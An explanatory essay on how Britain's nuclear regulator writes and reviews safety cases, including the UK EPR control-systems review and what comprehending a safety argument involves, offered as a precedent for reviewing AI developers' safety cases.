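# The UK nuclear safety case as a precedent for reviewing AI developers' safety arguments, including arguments drafted by AI

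## What a safety case is, in nuclear power and in AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. The term also refers to the documents that set out the argument. In Great Britain, the operator of a licensed nuclear site must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether it is good enough. Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write similar arguments, and people outside those companies have begun to review them.

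Definitions of a safety case vary a little. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors have used since June 2026, ties the argument to "each lifecycle stage of an installation". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a more general definition from safety engineering, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Because the case must be comprehensible, an argument that its readers cannot follow is defective under this definition, even if every fact in it is correct.

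### Claim, argument and evidence

ONR expects a safety case to let a reader trace a path from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the case must show to be true with appropriate confidence. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim, along with any assumptions and limitations. Evidence is the facts on which the reasoning is based.

The guide's example of a claim is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. Fission products are the intensely radioactive remains of split uranium atoms. In most reactors, a sealed metal tube around the fuel, called the cladding, holds them in.

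ONR gives only the claim, but a simplified argument for it might run as follows. Cladding fails if it gets too hot or stretches too far. In normal operation, it stays well below both limits. In each anticipated fault, such as the loss of a coolant pump, the protection system shuts the reactor down before the cladding reaches either limit. The cladding therefore stays sealed in both cases.

Each step needs its own evidence. Laboratory tests on cladding show its limits. Computer calculations show how hot the fuel gets in each fault, and a validation report compares the code's results with measured temperatures. Operating records from similar reactors show how often tubes have leaked.

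Setting out the argument like this also lets a reader see where it could fail. The list of faults may be incomplete. The code may be less accurate for fuel that has spent years in the reactor than for fresh fuel. A shutdown system may respond more slowly than the calculation assumes. A reader who only checked that every claim had a supporting document would miss all of these problems.

In a real case the claims form a hierarchy. The fuel claim supports a broader claim about the safety of the whole reactor, and depends on narrower claims about pumps, sensors and people. The top-level document is typically an overall safety report, which cites analyses, test data and training records. ONR does not prescribe a notation or layout, and tells inspectors not to insist on one.

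### Where the British regime came from

In 1957 one of the reactors that made plutonium at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts that the accident led to the country's first nuclear licensing Act, in 1959, and to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's forerunner. But the Act did not apply to Windscale, because it covered civil power generation and exempted the sites of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran the complex.

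Nuclear sites are still licensed under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated the 1959 Act and another Act of 1965. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the same year, though some familiar parts of the system came later and grew out of particular disputes. In the early 1970s the Inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the steam generators. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national utility a lot of money. The utility did not want to face such demands halfway through construction again. This led to a preliminary safety report before construction. Periodic reviews followed in the 1980s, when operators of Britain's oldest power reactors planned to run them well past their expected life of 20 to 25 years.

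The other formative choice was to regulate mainly through goals. A prescriptive rule fixes a number or a method, such as a maximum radiation dose, whereas a goal-based duty states an outcome, usually with some test of reasonableness, and leaves the organisation to decide how to reach it. British nuclear regulation uses both, but its central duties are goals. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Trimble, a nuclear inspector, explained in *Background to and experience using the NII's new safety assessment principles* (2008) that the Inspectorate did not specify what a safety case should contain. It set out its regulatory goals in the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which inspectors have used since 1979 to judge the cases they receive. Trimble stressed that the SAPs are neither design criteria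 nor mandatory standards.

The written argument matters so much because an inspector can't measure whether an operator has done everything reasonably practicable in the way they can check a dose limit with an instrument. The operator has to argue the point, and the inspector has to follow the argument.

Goal-setting regulation is hardest on newcomers. In *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, a consultant's paper, Brookes-Mann (2017) observed that established operators had learned what the regulator would accept by repeatedly submitting cases for approval. New operators had only the published guidance, which Brookes-Mann compared to preparing for a driving test with nothing but the Highway Code. Brookes-Mann suggested an approved code of practice for safety cases, but conceded the main counterargument, that a regulator that keeps its distance obliges operators to understand their own procedures.

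### Who owns the case, and what it must show

The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for the safety of a nuclear site or activity, which on a licensed site is the licensee. The UK government's *Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety Obligations* (2023) states that licensees have primary responsibility for safety under UK law. The dutyholder therefore writes the safety case or has it written, and owns it either way. ONR, a public corporation since 2014, assesses whether the case is adequate for the decision at hand.

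ONR expects the dutyholder to own its safety case, which means understanding it, including its assumptions and the limits derived from it. If contractors did some of the work, the dutyholder needs enough technical capability of its own to understand that work and act on it. It must also be able to use the case to manage safety, and to involve the people who will rely on it. Deputy chief inspector John Cowley raised the concern behind these expectations in 1999, at a conference for the Inspectorate's fortieth anniversary. He asked whether, after the privatisation of the electricity industry, licensees' staff still knew enough to understand and own the cases for their plants.

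ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence, and three of them bear directly on safety cases:

- **Licence Condition 14** requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for producing safety cases.
- **Licence Condition 15** requires arrangements to review and reassess them periodically and systematically. The condition sets no interval, but ONR expects a review at least every ten years unless the licensee can robustly justify a longer gap.
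- **Licence Condition 23** requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must identify the limits and conditions that keep the operation safe, known as operating rules. In the fuel example, a cap on reactor power might be one.

An adequate case is also expected to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which is the everyday name for the duty in the 1974 Act. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the dutyholder weighs the money, time or trouble a further safety measure would take against the risk it would remove. It may decline the measure only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure is still required if the burden only slightly outweighs the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a decade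 before Britain licensed its first reactor.

In practice, ONR asks what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why the dutyholder shouldn't do it. ONR does not consider whether the dutyholder can afford the measure. For familiar risks the answer is often short, because following established good practice is usually enough. Novel technology has less precedent to draw on, so ONR expects a fuller argument from first principles.

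The wording of this test may soon change. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", and Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* connects this remark with recent proposals for reform. A government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended in November 2025 that the law should ask only what is proportionate. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) responded with a narrower plan, in which ministers would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and aimed to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. The wider programme is behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR is also revising the SAPs and put its proposals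 out for consultation in July (ONR, 2026).

### From early design to decommissioning

ONR wants a safety case to show, before a risk exists, how the dutyholder will control the hazard that would create it, so the case has to develop alongside the plant. At the start it consists largely of claims, principles and statements of intent. By the time the plant operates, it should have full arguments and evidence. The guide describes a typical sequence, which dutyholders may adapt.

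| Stage | What the safety case typically does |
|---|---|
| Early design | Identifies the main hazards and gives confidence that a safe plant is possible in principle |
| Before construction | Shows that the detailed design meets its safety objectives, and lists the work still needed to confirm this |
| Before operation | Shows that the plant as built meets the safety criteria, and confirms its limits and conditions |
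| Operation | Shows that risks are ALARP, sets requirements for maintenance and training, and takes in modifications and experience |
| After operation | Shows that the remaining hazards stay under control, for example while workers remove the fuel |
| Decommissioning | Justifies the dismantling work and the handling of radioactive waste |

The order of construction explains some of this. Once the concrete has set, a layout that prevents safe maintenance is very expensive to correct. Engineers also need to know what was assumed at earlier stages. For example, those who later modify the shutdown system need to know what shutdown time the fuel's designers assumed.

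The first audience for a safety case is the dutyholder's own staff. ONR calls the dutyholder its "owner and prime user" and says its users, including operators, maintainers, supervisors and engineers, must be able to find their way around it. The case should also allow for independent review, including by the regulator. Practice has drifted from this. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Taskforce wanted safety cases returned to their original purpose as documents for dutyholders to use. The government agreed that they had become too detailed and were used mainly for regulatory compliance.

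### The idea reaches AI

A frontier AI safety case is a developer's structured argument that one of its most capable models is safe enough to train, use or release in a given way. The first detailed proposals came in 2024, from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues. Both groups cited the use of safety cases in established industries as a reason to try them. Feakins and colleagues record that Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought safety cases into their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research programme in the same year. They also find that much of the AI work follows established safety-case practice only loosely. Most of it concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas a nuclear case would start with the design. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks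 rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. The larger difference is that neither Britain nor the United States requires a developer to hold anything like a nuclear site licence before it trains or releases a frontier model, so a developer with a weak safety case, or none, breaches no licence condition. Outsiders have been able to review only what developers chose to write or agreed to share, including the risk reports that Anthropic publishes.

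In both fields, someone who did not write the argument has to decide whether to rely on it. Nuclear practice has never required the owner to write the whole safety case. Consultants have drafted safety cases for years, and ONR asks the dutyholder to understand their work. Its June 2026 guide extends this to AI. The dutyholder should disclose in the safety case where and how it used AI, whether to draft text, compile arguments or carry out analysis, and should oversee the results. The guide permits these uses but gives little further guidance on them. It leaves open how much of an argument a reviewer must understand before accepting it, and whether it matters who or what wrote the text.

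## How the UK nuclear regulator reviews a safety case

ONR's inspectors seldom read a whole safety case before judging it. They examine selected parts closely and expect the dutyholder's own reviewers to have covered the rest. ONR calls this work regulatory assessment. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) defines assessment as "the act of making a judgement by the consideration of relevant evidence". The inspector must judge, independently of the people who wrote the case, whether the submission is adequate.

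Assessment overlaps with verification, audit and approval, but each has its own purpose. Someone who verifies a fuel temperature calculation checks the inputs, the method and the arithmetic. An auditor checks whether people followed the procedure, for example whether a qualified engineer signed off the calculation before anyone used it. Approval is the legal decision that lets the work go ahead. ONR calls this "permissioning" and keeps the word "approval" for a specific legal power. An inspector assessing the safety case judges whether its argument justifies that decision. The argument may still fail when the calculation is correct and the paperwork is in order, for example because the list of faults leaves out the worst one.

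### Review inside the dutyholder

Several groups inside the dutyholder should already have tried to find fault with a safety case before it reaches ONR. The number depends on what could go wrong. Under ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on producing safety cases, licensees should grade each document by the hazard that could arise if someone planned or carried out the work badly, rather than by the expected risk, which assumes that everyone does the job properly.

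For the most significant cases, the sequence usually runs like this:

1. Colleagues of the authors review the work. They check that the authors have identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods.
2. Independent assessors then examine the case. They come from outside the groups that wrote it and that will operate the plant.
3. The licensee's nuclear safety committee considers the case and gives advice.
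4. Managers of appropriate seniority approve it, and the licensee submits it to ONR.

ONR's *NNB GenCo* (2013) describes how the company behind Hinkley Point C, a new nuclear power station in south-west England, planned to run this sequence. Independent reviewers had to clear each main safety report before it went to the nuclear safety committee. If the committee asked for changes, the revised report went back to the reviewers and then to the committee. ONR and another committee, which oversaw the company's operations, could also send the report back to the beginning. Restarting the review takes time, but it prevents anyone from adding unreviewed changes to a report already cleared.

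Smaller changes received less scrutiny. Some modifications could raise the risk significantly, but not seriously, if they were badly designed. Independent reviewers saw these only if the person reviewing the design thought it necessary, and the nuclear safety committee heard about them afterwards.

ONR also checks whether staff follow these arrangements. At Hinkley Point C, an inspector examined how the company applied them to fault studies, the analysis of what happens when equipment fails. The company's specialist understood the arrangements well but did not know what independent review the summary of the fault studies chapter might receive. The company also had not produced the design acceptance records that its instructions seemed to require for sections copied word for word from an earlier generic report. ONR asked to discuss these gaps but found no reason in them to refuse a licence.

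ONR usually talks to the licensee before the formal submission. These meetings help inspectors understand the proposal and let them warn the licensee if it is about to rule out a safer option. But ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) cautions inspectors against meeting too early or too often, because ONR could lose some of its independence and the licensee could wrongly assume ONR has accepted an immature proposal. If a project is short of time, ONR may take a late draft so that inspectors can get to know it. They give no formal feedback on the draft, and their final assessment has to rest on the version the licensee has approved.

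### The yardsticks: the SAPs and relevant good practice

When the submission arrives, a lead inspector decides how closely to examine it, based on the hazard, the novelty and complexity of the proposal, the safety margins, how much safety relies on people acting correctly, and the licensee's record. ONR may take a minor submission for information only, and the licensee can then proceed under its own arrangements. For more serious submissions, the lead inspector asks for advice from specialist inspectors in fields such as structural integrity or control systems.

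Dallas warned the specialists against "passive reading". Before reading much of the submission, an inspector should work out what an adequate one would contain, including the topics it should cover and the standards it should meet, and then compare the submission with those expectations. This mainly guards against omissions, which Dallas thought were often the most serious shortcomings. An inspector who simply follows the submission's argument from page to page is likely to miss any hazard that its writers missed.

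The SAPs supply many of these expectations, though not every principle applies to every facility. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the consultation draft, lets the inspector choose which principles matter in each case. It also puts the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle. A dutyholder may depart from the SAPs altogether if it can show that its approach is equally safe.

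ONR also judges a safety case against relevant good practice, meaning practice it has already assessed and judged to meet the requirement in question. To judge whether a risk is ALARP, for example, an inspector can compare a proposed shutdown system with those ONR has accepted elsewhere. If the proposal is weaker, the dutyholder has to explain why. The SAPs and ONR's technical guides are among the main written sources of good practice.

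Dallas called good practice only a starting point where the circumstances differ from those in which it developed, as they do for a novel design. An inspector's report should state specifically how far the submission meets good practice. Dallas did not accept a general assurance that the submission meets the intent of the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs).

### Why inspectors sample, and what they can miss

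ONR gives two reasons for not reading everything. First, Dallas wrote that it is "seldom possible or necessary" to assess a whole submission, and that sampling limits the effort and makes better use of it. Second, the dutyholder is responsible for controlling the hazard, so an inspector who checked every line would be repeating the dutyholder's work. ONR treats this responsibility as the premise for sampling in its site inspections.

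An inspector normally starts with a broad review of the main claims and arguments. Most of the detailed work then goes into areas that are highly significant, novel or uncertain, with a few samples from less important areas. Dallas particularly recommended the "deep thin slice", the inspectors' term for picking a narrow topic and examining it in full depth.

In the earlier fuel example, an inspector might pick one fault, the loss of a coolant pump, and check the claim that the cladding stays sealed. The inspector would trace that claim to the temperature calculation, then to the report that validates the computer code, and then to the measurements behind that report. If the measurements came only from fresh fuel, the calculation for older fuel would lack support. The same gap would probably affect every other fault analysis in which the dutyholder used that code.

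Dallas advised inspectors to pursue any weakness they find, because it is "most unlikely to be an isolated case". They should take further samples and check them for that weakness alone. For inspections of the plant itself, three or four samples are generally enough, and the inspector should normally choose them so that the dutyholder cannot offer its best work. When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples but examine each one in the same depth.

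An inspector who checks only a sample of a safety case's claims can miss a fatal flaw. Suppose a safety case makes 400 claims, and an inspector examines 40 at random and spots every flaw in those 40, though in practice this depends on how well they understand each claim. If one claim has a fatal flaw, the inspector has a 10% chance of catching it. If eight claims have fatal flaws, the chance of missing all eight is roughly 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the inspector has about a 57% chance of finding at least one.

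So a sample of this size is much more likely to catch a widespread problem than a single mistake. The inspector would need to examine about 100 claims to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight flaws, and 360 to have the same chance of finding the single flaw.

Choosing claims by risk can improve the chance of finding the flaw. For example, the inspector might mark 80 of the 400 claims as significant, novel or uncertain, then examine 32 of those and only 8 of the other 320. If there is a 70% chance that the single flaw is among the 80, the inspector has about a 29% chance of catching it, compared with 10% for a random sample. If the inspector's judgement about where flaws are likely is no better than guesswork, the chance drops back to 10%. If the flaw is in one of the 320 claims that looked routine, the chance is only 2.5%, which is worse than with a random sample.

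Sampling the 400 claims won't reveal a hazard that the authors never thought of, because none of the claims is about it. The inspector may find it by using their own list of expectations, as long as they have thought of the hazard.

Because ONR reads only part of a safety case, it gets better evidence about how well the dutyholder produces safety cases than about any particular claim it hasn't read. A careless team will probably make several related mistakes, and examining one part of the case in depth has a fair chance of exposing one. To catch a lone mistake in an ordinary-looking calculation, ONR depends heavily on the dutyholder's own checkers.

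### From questions to a decision

Inspectors' questions start as requests for clarification, which the dutyholder may answer in writing or in a meeting. Dallas advised caution about assurances given without supporting documents. An inspector can sometimes accept one, for example if the point is not central to the case, or if the speaker is competent to make the statement and is not just repeating someone else. The written record should name the speaker, partly to remind them of their responsibility. If the point is central, the dutyholder must produce evidence, even if that means repeating the original work.

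When an inspector raises a valid concern, dutyholders often ask what would satisfy the inspector. Inspectors may explain what the law requires and what counts as good practice, but they should not prescribe the answer, because the dutyholder has to take responsibility for it.

Inspectors may also miss an issue that involves two specialisms. For example, an inspector of control systems and an inspector of fault analysis might each assume that the other is checking how quickly the shutdown system must act. Dallas therefore asked inspectors to agree at the start who would cover the issues where their subjects overlap.

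Each specialist normally records their judgement in an assessment report. An accident may happen long after the assessment, so someone else must be able to reconstruct the reasoning from the report. The legal standard is whether the inspector did what a reasonable, suitably qualified person would have done.

For formal permissions, the inspector also rates the submission green, amber or red. The rating is based on the case as the dutyholder first formally submitted it, before any improvements that ONR obtained. If ONR had to ask for major changes before it could give permission, it should follow up the failure in the dutyholder's own review process.

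The lead inspector combines the specialists' advice in a project assessment report, which recommends whether ONR should let the work proceed. In especially contentious cases, the manager making the decision can ask other senior or independent inspectors for written views. These inspectors normally have five working days to reply, and may not confer until all of them have done so.

The decision often releases a hold point, a stage that a project may not pass until ONR agrees. ONR can create hold points using its primary powers under the licence conditions, and a licensee that fails to comply commits an offence. It can also use derived powers, which licensees grant it through their own arrangements. Derived powers are more flexible but have no statutory force. If a licensee ignores them, ONR can fall back on its primary powers.

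A hold point can come years before nuclear fuel arrives on site, because construction can rule out safer options. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) records that in November 2024 the regulator permitted the installation of the first reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the reactor core, at Hinkley Point C. Nobody had installed one in the UK for more than 30 years.

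ONR typically tells licensees to plan on three months for a permission, though the time varies with the scope and quality of the submission. Reviews of whole reactor designs take much longer. ONR sets no standard number of staff or hours for an assessment. Dallas left the amount of effort to judgement, and insisted only that a shortage of time should not reduce the depth of the work.

### How questioning changed the UK EPR

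The Generic Design Assessment is ONR's review of a reactor design before a developer commits to building it on a particular site. The company that wants to sell or build the design submits the safety case. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) explains that inspectors examined the main claims in Step 2, the arguments in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. ONR still uses the process, and a small reactor from Rolls-Royce is now in Step 3.

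One of the first designs to go through it was the UK EPR, a large reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA. ONR's forerunner, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), carried out most of the review. The reactor's control and instrumentation systems are the sensors, computers, displays and switches that run it and shut it down in an emergency. The regulator's most serious objection to these systems concerned how they fitted together.

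The design relied on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, which shuts the reactor down. SPPA-T2000 ran much of the everyday control and also provided backup protection. The same company had originally developed both, and many connections linked them.

An inspector reviewed this arrangement at the start of Step 3, and HSE raised its concerns at a meeting in Germany in January 2009. HSE made them formal in a letter that April, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), and warned that the problem could stop the design from passing. HSE judged that the architecture appeared "overly complex".

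Part of the concern was about independence. Nuclear engineers sort safety equipment into classes, and Class 1 equipment is the most important and must meet the strictest standards. In the UK EPR, lower-class systems could send commands to the Class 1 protection system, which shuts down the reactor. These commands could, for example, permit or veto its actions. A fault in a less carefully built system might therefore interfere with the protection system. British practice was usually to let information flow only out of the protection system. The operators also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls.

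HSE also doubted the reliability figures. EDF and AREVA claimed that the main protection system would fail once in every 100,000 times it was needed, and the backup platform once in every 10,000. Nuclear industry standards and guidance normally allowed no claim better than one in 10,000 for a computer-based system. To HSE's knowledge, the developers of the backup platform had also not followed nuclear standards for protection systems.

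Multiplying the two figures gave a one-in-a-billion chance that both systems would fail. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which was hard to show because of the systems' shared origin and their many connections. For comparison, HSE pointed to Sizewell B, Britain's most recent power reactor, where the claim was one in ten million for a computer-based system backed up by a hardware-based one.

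EDF and AREVA could not simply claim lower reliability, because when they had tested lower figures, the estimated risk from the reactor had risen close to or above the SAPs' benchmarks. They would probably have to change the design to make a credible claim.

HSE suggested one possible change, a backup that did not use computers. It noted that an EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, which suggested that the measure was reasonably practicable. HSE could therefore rely on relevant good practice and ask why the British version should lack the same protection, and it did not have to prove that the computers would fail.

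The letter asked for a plan within about five weeks and a full response by the end of August. Meanwhile, HSE's contractor carried out three more detailed reviews, covering the safety arguments, the architecture, and the differences between the main and backup systems. For the last two, the contractor used the SAPs and international standards to list the features that any reactor should have, then compared the UK EPR with that list. HSE had selected nearly 50 of the SAPs for the review of the arguments.

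According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the contractor's work confirmed the initial concerns. It also found the safety case hard to trace. EDF and AREVA said that they complied with the SAPs, but their report rarely cited the evidence. When they issued a new version in June 2009, many paragraphs ended with a general reference that could mean any of several documents.

EDF and AREVA then committed to several changes:

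| Feature | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the main protection system | Lower-class systems could send it commands | Information flows outwards only, unless EDF and AREVA can justify an exception |
| Backup protection | A second computer platform | The second platform, plus a non-computerised system |
| Operators' displays and manual controls | None in Class 1 | Class 1 displays and controls |
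| Claimed failure rate, main platform | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claimed failure rate, second platform | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Claimed failure rate, non-computerised system | No such system | 1 in 1,000 |

The three new figures also multiply to one in a billion, but the claims for the computers are far more modest, and the third system, the new backup, does not share their technology. ONR still required EDF and AREVA to justify the figures, separately and in combination, and to show that the backup was different enough from the computers.

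The regulator's objection was only partly a British preference. The architecture that EDF and AREVA submitted was identical to that of the EPR at Flamanville in France and reflected French standards, so some of the disagreement came from different national practices. But Process Engineering's *Nuclear reactors spark concerns over lack of safety/control separation* (2009) reported that the French and Finnish regulators had also raised issues with AREVA about the EPR's control systems.

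Independent assessors within the companies reviewed the case before the regulator did. The revision history in EDF and AREVA's safety report (2012) shows that one control and instrumentation chapter went to these assessors in January 2008, and that their comments were incorporated by late April. The history does not record what they thought of the architecture. But the changes that HSE later sought, including Class 1 manual controls and the non-computerised backup, appear only in a later revision, so the companies' own independent assessment had not been enough to bring them about.

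HSE closed the formal issue in November 2010, 19 months after the letter, as Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue* reported. Some actions were still outstanding, and during Step 4 the inspectors found further issues that EDF and AREVA had to resolve before nuclear safety-related construction could start. ONR published its final report on the control systems in March 2013, five years after the Step 2 report and nearly four years after the letter.

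While working on a related question about frequent faults, EDF and AREVA proposed further changes of their own to the control systems, including a new signal to protect the reactor if it lost its normal water supply and the main protection system also failed. ONR's inspector judged that these changes would significantly improve safety.

ONR's final conclusion was still qualified. Based on the sample ONR had examined, the inspector was "broadly satisfied" that EDF and AREVA had presented an adequate safety case for the control systems. The companies had not yet completed the detailed design, so ONR left a list of findings for each future site to address. ONR later raised the question of independence again with the designers of the UK HPR1000, a reactor from the Chinese company CGN and its partners. *Demonstration of independence between C&I systems* (2019) gave them six weeks to agree a plan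 for resolving it.

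## What it means to comprehend a safety argument

EDF and AREVA's one-in-a-billion claim for the UK EPR was easy to follow because it came from multiplying two failure rates. The regulator's inspectors understood the arithmetic, but they objected because they also saw that multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

A reader comprehends a safety argument if they can restate it, say what each step depends on, and say what would defeat it. A reviewer also needs to notice what the argument leaves out.

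### From following the words to noticing what is missing

Someone who understands the words in the EPR argument knows what a protection system is and what it means for one to fail when needed. They can find the two figures and see that someone has multiplied them, but they may still not know why the reactor has two platforms.

Someone restating the argument has to put the reasoning in their own words. For example, they might say that the reactor loses its automatic protection only if both platforms fail at once, and that because each fails rarely, both should fail together very rarely. Repeating the report's summary doesn't count, because people can do that without knowing which sentences the conclusion depends on.

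Next, the reader has to know what each step depends on. The multiplication depends on independence, and each figure depends on evidence about a particular system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), two computer scientists who work on safety arguments, treat reasoning steps and evidence differently. A reader can use logic to check whether a step's conclusion follows if its premises are true. Tests and measurements support a claim only to some degree, so the reader has to judge how strongly they support it.

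A defeater is something that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. For the EPR, one possible defeater was a software error common to both platforms. Suppose the main platform does fail once in 100,000 times, as claimed, but one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that also disables the backup. Both would then fail together about once in ten million times (1/100,000 × 1/100). That is a hundred times as often as EDF and AREVA claimed, even if their figure for each platform is right.

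Rushby (2017) argued in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that a compelling argument must be indefeasible, which roughly means that no new information would change a careful reader's mind. Comprehending an argument is less demanding, because the reader only has to know what kind of information would change their mind.

Omissions are harder to spot. The inspectors also objected that the EPR's operators had no manual controls of the highest safety class. A reader could have checked every step of the reliability argument without noticing this, because the argument was about something else. The reader would have to know what controls other reactors have and what can go wrong without them. Dallas's warning against passive reading was aimed at this problem.

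Standard guidance for reviewers instead separates understanding an argument from looking for ways to defeat it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. The reviewer identifies the argument's key points, checks its structure for errors such as circular reasoning, checks that it is complete and unambiguous, and looks for ways to defeat it. A reviewer could therefore understand an argument without yet knowing what would defeat it. That standard of understanding seems too weak for a safety decision, because someone who can recite the EPR multiplication but can't see why a shared software error matters hasn't understood the calculation.

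### Readability, agreement and trust

How readable a text is depends on who is reading it. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two ways to set out safety arguments without diagrams, drawing on psychological studies of reading. In those studies, fully explicit text helped people who knew little about the subject, while people who already knew it could learn more from a text that left them some gaps to fill. Heavner and Holloway also warned that repeating information may make a reader more confident in an argument than the system's strength justifies, so an author can make a text more persuasive without helping anyone understand it.

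A reader can comprehend an argument and disagree with it, as HSE did with the EPR's reliability figures. A bad argument also doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, pointed out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them has many flaws.

A reader who trusts the author has a reason to believe a claim without comprehending the argument for it. Nobody can review a large safety case without some trust, but trust is little help when something changes. If an operator wants to run its reactor at higher power after the engineers who calculated the fuel temperatures have retired, its staff need to know what the calculation assumed, and they can't learn that from the engineers' good reputation.

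### Three difficult cases

A safety case fails its purpose if nobody can follow it, even if all of it is correct. The plant would be safe, but its operators wouldn't know which limits matter or why, and the regulator would have no grounds of its own for letting it run.

The situation is different if only one piece of evidence is impenetrable. Suppose a computer proves that the shutdown software always sends its signal when it should. The proof is too long for anyone to follow, but a separate program has checked every step. As Rushby explains in notes on the website of SRI International, a research institute in California, such a proof shows that one formal description (typically of the software) is consistent with another (typically of what the software is meant to do). The proof is one item of evidence in a safety case, and other parts of the case have to connect it to the real plant. People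 can reasonably rely on the proof if they understand what it proves, what it assumes, and why they should believe the checker.

A safety argument can be clear but false. Suppose one argues that the fuel is safe in a power cut because a backup pump starts within 10 seconds and the fuel can survive for 30 seconds without cooling. Anyone can follow this argument and see that it would fail if the pump took 40 seconds to start.

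A reader can comprehend a safety argument that has a false premise, as this one does if the pump takes 40 seconds. But a reader who comprehends the argument knows that it depends on that figure, and so knows to time the pump. Someone who merely found the argument convincing would have no particular reason to do that.

**Nobody may understand the case as a whole.** A control engineer knows that the computers take up to 2 seconds to detect a fault and send the shutdown signal. A mechanical engineer knows that the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, then take up to 2.5 seconds to drop into the core. A fuel analyst has shown that the cladding survives if the rods are in place within 4 seconds of the fault. Each is right about their own part, but nobody has added the two times and found that shutdown can take 4.5 seconds, half a second longer than the fuel analysis allows.

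Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found a similar gap in a preliminary safety case for European airspace. The case's argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. It did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a controller in the next region.

No individual can master every part of a nuclear safety case, so a group has to understand it together. At least one member must understand how the parts fit together. That person must know, for example, what the fuel calculation is for, which inputs it takes from other specialists, and whether everyone's assumptions match, but doesn't need to be able to repeat the calculation. Reviewers can also check each other's parts. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers each examined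 a separate branch of an AI developer's argument, then critiqued each other's work.

### ONR's standard

ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) listed eight qualities of a good safety case. One was that it should be "intelligible", which ONR defined as "understandable and accessible to meet the needs of its users". ONR has no test that requires a reader to restate an argument or list its defeaters.

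The guide that replaced it in June 2026 lists nine qualities, and the equivalent one is "usable". ONR now expects all users to be able to understand the case, and asks for a logical structure, clear and succinct language, available references and no unnecessary complexity. According to ONR, the new guide did not fundamentally change the standards for safety cases, apart from adding guidance on AI, so the new word shifts the emphasis towards use without making the standard stricter or more lenient.

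Different users need to understand different things. An operator needs to know the cap on reactor power, what it protects, and what to do if the reactor exceeds it. A maintenance engineer needs to know how quickly the shutdown system has to respond. Neither needs to be able to check the computer code behind those limits. The 2022 guide therefore told inspectors to judge how readable each document is for its target audience. The top-level report has many kinds of reader, whereas a detailed modelling report may be read by only a few specialists.

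The regulator is not the main reader of a safety case, though the case must allow for independent review. So a document that an inspector struggles with isn't necessarily defective. A report on fuel behaviour may suit the site's fuel engineers but baffle a control systems inspector. The inspector can ask a colleague for help, as the 2022 guide recommended when an argument balances risks across several specialisms and the reasoning behind its conclusion is unclear.

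Inspectors cannot assume that a safety case is usable just because they find it easy to read. An inspector who has read dozens of safety reports may easily follow one that a shift supervisor would struggle to understand. A better test is to ask the supervisor why a particular limit is set where it is, and what could happen if the plant went beyond it.

Inspectors still need to comprehend the parts of a safety case on which they base their own judgement. The 2022 guide gave them some help by advising that it might not be appropriate to assess a case yet if its documents contained arguments and evidence but no clear overall claims.

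A case can be usable without being adequate. ONR covers the harder parts of comprehension under other qualities. An "evidential" case identifies its key assumptions and how sensitive the conclusions are to them. A "balanced" one includes a frank account of its weaknesses, and a "complete" one covers all the faults and hazards. But these are demands on the authors, and requiring them to write the weaknesses down doesn't ensure that a reader will understand why those weaknesses matter.

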